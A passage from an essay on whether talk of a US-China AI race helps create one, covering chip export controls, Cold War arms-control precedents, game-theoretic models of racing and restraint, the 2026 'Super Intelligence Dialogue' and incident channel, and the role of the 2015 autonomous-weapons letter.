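The simplest reply to the charge that talk of a race is self-fulfilling is that rivalry between the United States and China produces the talk. China published its plan to lead the world in AI before most Americans had heard of an AI race, and the two countries disagree about Taiwan and trade whatever they call their competition. If rivalry causes both the talk and the spending, both will rise together even if the talk has no effect. Hagendorff, who dislikes the race narrative, thought in 2019 that a race was already under way in practice.

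This reply is stronger for competition in AI generally than for a race to superintelligence, for which there is much less evidence on the Chinese side. Ó hÉigeartaigh's position reflects this difference. In 2018 he and Cave accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, but he now calls the story of a race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction".

Actions may also matter more than words. Chinese officials can dismiss an American speech as meant for voters, but not the chip controls of October 2022, which limited what Chinese companies could buy. Such controls would make a country want its own chips even if nobody had mentioned a race. Luna Sun, in *China's quest for AI self-reliance undeterred by Trump's new action plan*, reports that the Action Plan left tight restrictions on key technologies in place, and that some analysts expected Chinese firms to hold 55% of the domestic market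 by 2027.

But belief in a race helped to produce the controls, so the talk may have had its effect through them. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how the same rhetoric wins government support at home and gives China a reason to join a race.

Since 2025 the American government has relaxed some chip controls while talking more about winning. In principle, China's response could show whether the talk or the controls matter more. If the talk matters more, China should be moving towards a race, and if the controls matter more, it should be moving away from one. The brief mention of AGI in its Five-Year Plan is not enough evidence for either conclusion.

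Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis, applies the charge to the "Manhattan Project" for AGI that the US-China commission recommended in 2024. He argues that following the recommendation might trigger the race that the commission claimed to be responding to. The original Manhattan Project is a reasonable precedent, because Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb during the war, but Stalin turned the work into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Supporters of racing usually reply that China would race in any case. If they are right, restraint by the United States would achieve nothing, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the talk would be harmless. Public evidence of China's aims does not support their claim so far, though those aims could change.

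### From warnings to agreements

Warnings of an arms race have sometimes helped to limit one. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, partly because both feared that defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. People who describe an arms race can therefore be asking for a treaty to limit it.

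An arms control agreement may be harder to reach for AI. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues argue that traditional arms control does not suit AGI, and propose new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. In 2018, an analyst writing in Defense One doubted that governments could restrict a technology that private companies develop in the open. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that countries start by sharing what they learn about keeping AI safe, which requires less trust. Each has a reason to share, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

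Sharing would make a race less dangerous but might make it more likely. In the model above, cutting the chance of losing control from 20% to 5% turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries then race, although the average result is still much better than that of a race at the higher risk.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not limit it to machines far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to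 meet by November.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to use the talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

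The agreement is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling, because two governments that had heard for years that they were in a race still agreed to talk. It is weaker evidence that the race narrative has lost influence, because Trump said at the same time that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

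In an assurance game, talks help if they give each side a reason to trust the other. An incident channel could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but Beijing would not learn from it whether an American company was holding back. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked as intended, and both countries went on building missiles. Beijing could learn more from comparing tests before release, if the two sides shared results as well as methods.

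### Did the campaigners help to start it?

The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted to prevent an arms race, but they also made the phrase famous. If talk of a race can create one, their warning may have helped create this one.

A warning like theirs can push a government toward restraint or toward racing. The claim that a race would be terrible makes restraint more attractive. In the first game above, leaders who come to believe that mutual racing is worth 1 instead of 2 need to be only 50% sure that their rival will hold back, instead of 67%. But the signatories also wrote that a race would be "virtually inevitable" once any major power went ahead, which gives each government a reason to doubt the others. If that lowered leaders' confidence from 80% to 60%, restraint would still be the better choice only for those who had also accepted that a race would be terrible. If a general believed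 that a race was coming and that his country could win it, the letter would only make him doubt his rivals more.

There is little sign that talk of a race created one on a large scale. The Pentagon's plans for autonomous systems were older than the letter. The letter seems to have influenced the words people later used about rivalry with China more than their reasons for discussing it. It is much harder to show that the letter led anyone to build a weapon.

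OpenAI and later Anthropic are clearer cases of worry adding to a race, because the founders of each responded to the danger they saw by creating another competitor.
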